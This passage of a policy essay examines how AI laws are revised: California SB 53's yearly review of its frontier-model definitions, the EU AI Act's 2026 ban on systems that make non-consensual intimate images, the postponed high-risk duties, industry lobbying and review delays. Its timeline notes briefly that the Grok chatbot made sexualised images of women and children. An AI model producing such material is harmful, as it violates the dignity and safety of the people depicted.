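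### California's yearly review

California's SB 53 has a narrower mechanism. The law covers "frontier models", which it defines as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. This threshold will become outdated if developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing power. The state's Department of Technology must therefore recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must consider input from academics, companies and others, and whether developers can tell in advance if the law will apply to them. The legislature then decides whether to change the definitions.

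This should help keep the law focused on the most capable models. But the department does not have to review the definition of catastrophic risk, so it can recommend changing which companies the law covers without considering whether the law covers the right harms.

### The ban on AI that makes intimate images

The EU has already added a ban to the AI Act. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The harm was well known long before that:

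| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2019 | Journalists report on DeepNude, an app that turns photographs of clothed women into fake nudes |
| 14 May 2024 | The EU adopts a directive that requires countries to make it a crime to share such images |
| 13 June 2024 | The EU adopts the AI Act, with no ban on the systems that make them |
| June–July 2025 | Several respondents raise the problem in the Commission's consultation |
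| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes to amend the AI Act, but does not propose a ban |
| January 2026 | There is public outrage after Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, makes sexualised images of women and children |
| 26 March 2026 | Parliament adopts its amendments, including a ban |
| 13 May 2026 | The Council undertakes to accept the version agreed with Parliament |
| 20 May 2026 | The Commission's first yearly review reports a "potential regulatory gap" |
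| 8 July 2026 | The amending law is signed |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban applies |

The formal review came a week after Parliament and the Council had agreed on the ban, according to the vote dates in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) and the law itself. Commission staff may have shared their findings earlier, and the new law mentions the duty to keep the bans under review. But the reason it gives for the ban is "technological and societal developments", including the widespread use of these systems.

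Monitoring by providers seems to have played no part. The makers of these apps had no duty under the Act to monitor harm and little reason to do so voluntarily. The Commission's evidence came mostly from press reports, and its data ended in May 2025, months before the outrage over Grok. Victims, journalists and politicians appear to have mattered much more. Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push* credits Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who led the Parliament's work on the amendments.

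The ban came about seven and a half years after the first reports on DeepNude, but only about eight months after Parliament's amendments. It is encouraging that the EU could act fairly quickly once enough politicians wanted a ban, but intimate images are a favourable case. Each picture has an identifiable victim, almost everyone agrees that it is wrong, and a journalist can explain the problem in a sentence. None of this is true of a small loss of independence spread over millions of people.

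The ban combines specific and broad wording. It defines the material precisely, down to which parts of the body count as intimate. A provider breaks the rule if it markets a system meant to make such material. It also breaks the rule if its system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards and people can foreseeably and repeatedly use it to make the material without significant technical changes. According to the European Parliament and Council of the European Union, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. This standard can rise as filters improve, without another amendment. Providers must also correct misuse that they observe or that others report, which gives some companies a reason to monitor their systems after launch.

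### The delay in the same law

The same law that added the ban also postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems. For uses such as hiring, the delay is sixteen months, to December 2027. Lawmakers explained that the technical standards were late and countries had been slow to set up their authorities, and that these problems would have made compliance much more expensive.

These were real problems. A company can hardly follow an unfinished standard, and the Commission had missed its own February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems are high-risk. But lawmakers' reasons all concerned the cost and difficulty of applying the rules, and they did not claim that hiring software had turned out to be less harmful than they had thought.

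The delay also postpones the evidence that later reviews will need. The Commission must review the areas of the high-risk list by 2 August 2028, only eight months after the duties for those uses begin. Even then, many older systems will be exempt until their makers change them significantly. The first major review of the list may therefore have little monitoring data, and governments could again say that it is too early to change anything.

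### Legal uncertainty

Companies want to know which rules they will face in three years, and frequent revision makes those rules harder to predict. McCray and colleagues suggest that many companies would prefer a poor rule to a changing one, and they found that regulators also have reasons to prefer stability. Punishing a company for breaking a rule that the government may soon relax seems unfair, and an agency that keeps changing its rules can look weak.

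But unplanned changes are more disruptive than planned ones. A company that had spent heavily to be ready for August 2026 learned for certain only that summer that it had sixteen more months, while a competitor that had done nothing was rewarded. A fixed review date, a published list of what the review can change, and a notice period would let companies prepare. Broad wording also causes uncertainty, even if nobody amends it. When the ban on intimate images began to apply, the Commission was still consulting on draft guidelines on its meaning, with comments due by 8 January 2027.

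Frequent revision is least justified where little new evidence is likely to appear. A rule that companies must tell people when they are talking to a machine probably needs reviewing less often than a list of the riskiest uses of AI.

### Industry influence

Each review gives companies another chance to weaken a rule, and they can afford to take part every time. Of the 409 organisations that answered the Commission's consultation, 150 were companies and 93 were associations, while only 56 were civil society organisations and five were consumer organisations. The Commission counted everyone who skipped the question about new bans as satisfied with the existing ones. By that count, slightly more than 10% of respondents wanted further bans, but the share among those with an opinion may have been much higher.

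This does not show that companies determined the outcome. Most respondents did not ask the Commission to remove any ban, and the Commission still reported the gap on intimate images. Companies also know things regulators need to learn, such as whether a safeguard works. But McCray and colleagues suspect that public interest groups avoid reopening old rules because they expect to be outspent.

The air pollution programme offers a partial remedy, because independent scientists check the evidence before anyone discusses policy. In the EU, the AI Office develops the method for the reviews, but it is part of the Commission, which decides what to propose. The Commission could ask the Act's panel of independent scientists to publish its own assessment first. It could also pay public panels and consumer groups to take part, so that the people affected do not have to compete with companies' lobbying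 budgets.

### Revision that only loosens

Critics may suspect that "adaptive" is a euphemism for deregulation, and the 2026 amendments partly support them. Besides the delay, lawmakers narrowed the definition of a safety component, so fewer products will count as high-risk. They also simplified registration and softened the duty to make sure that staff understand AI. But they added the two bans and gave the AI Office stronger powers. Counting these changes would be misleading, because one postponed duty may matter more than several new powers.

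Revisions can loosen rules as well as tighten them. The EPA's reviews tightened some air pollution limits and relaxed others, depending on the evidence. The AI Act lets the Commission remove a use from the high-risk list only if the use no longer poses significant risks and removing it would not reduce the overall level of protection. These conditions do not bind Parliament and the Council, which can amend the Act as they like.

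The evidence may favour loosening rules, because a company can calculate precisely what a rule costs it, whereas people slightly harmed by an AI system may not even know it. If nobody measures the harm, the rule will appear to have costs and no benefits. Lawmakers could guard against this by requiring that every proposal to relax a duty include the findings from monitoring. If there is no monitoring data, that would be a reason to collect some first.

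### Compliance on paper

A new rule only helps if people follow it. On 3 December 2026, the day after the ban on intimate images took effect, *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU. This shows that many operators did not withdraw voluntarily, but one day is far too short to judge a law, and authorities may yet act against them. A fairer test would be to count accessible sites again after six months and, because a site that closes may reopen under another name, to ask schools and victims' organisations whether they are seeing fewer cases.

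Promised reviews can also fail to happen, and McCray and colleagues could not confirm that six promised cycles had taken place. The AI Act requires a review of its bans once a year, but the first report appeared almost 22 months after the Act entered into force. In the United States, people could go to court over the EPA's delays. In the EU, governments and other institutions can sue the Commission for failing to act, but ordinary citizens usually cannot. As a simple improvement, the Commission could publish, with each review, what it did about every problem it had flagged the year before.

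### A pace slower than the technology

Even a punctual review takes time. Suppose that reviews happen every T months and that lawmakers need L months to turn a finding into a rule that applies. If a harm becomes clear at a random moment, then

average delay = T/2 + L

and the longest delay is T + L. The 2026 amendments took just over 12 months from the Commission's proposal to the start of the ban. With L = 12, the delays would be:

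| Review cycle | Average delay | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|
| Every year | 18 months | 24 months |
| Every four years | 36 months | 60 months |

This assumes that reviewers notice the harm at the first opportunity, which is optimistic when the impact is diffuse. A provider that updates its chatbot every month would release 18 versions during the average delay under a yearly cycle, and 36 under a four-year cycle.

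More frequent reviews would help only a little, because L would soon account for most of the delay. A better approach is to write rules that don't depend on a particular version of a product. For example, a duty to measure how updates affect people's contact with friends would still make sense if the model behind the chatbot were replaced. Lawmakers can also allow temporary action while they consider a permanent rule. Article 82 of the AI Act lets authorities order a provider to fix a high-risk system that meets every requirement but still endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Companion chatbots are mostly outside the high-risk list, so this power would rarely apply to them. Extending it to the most widely used chatbots, with a time limit and a right of appeal, would let a regulator act on a serious finding within weeks while lawmakers decide on a permanent rule.
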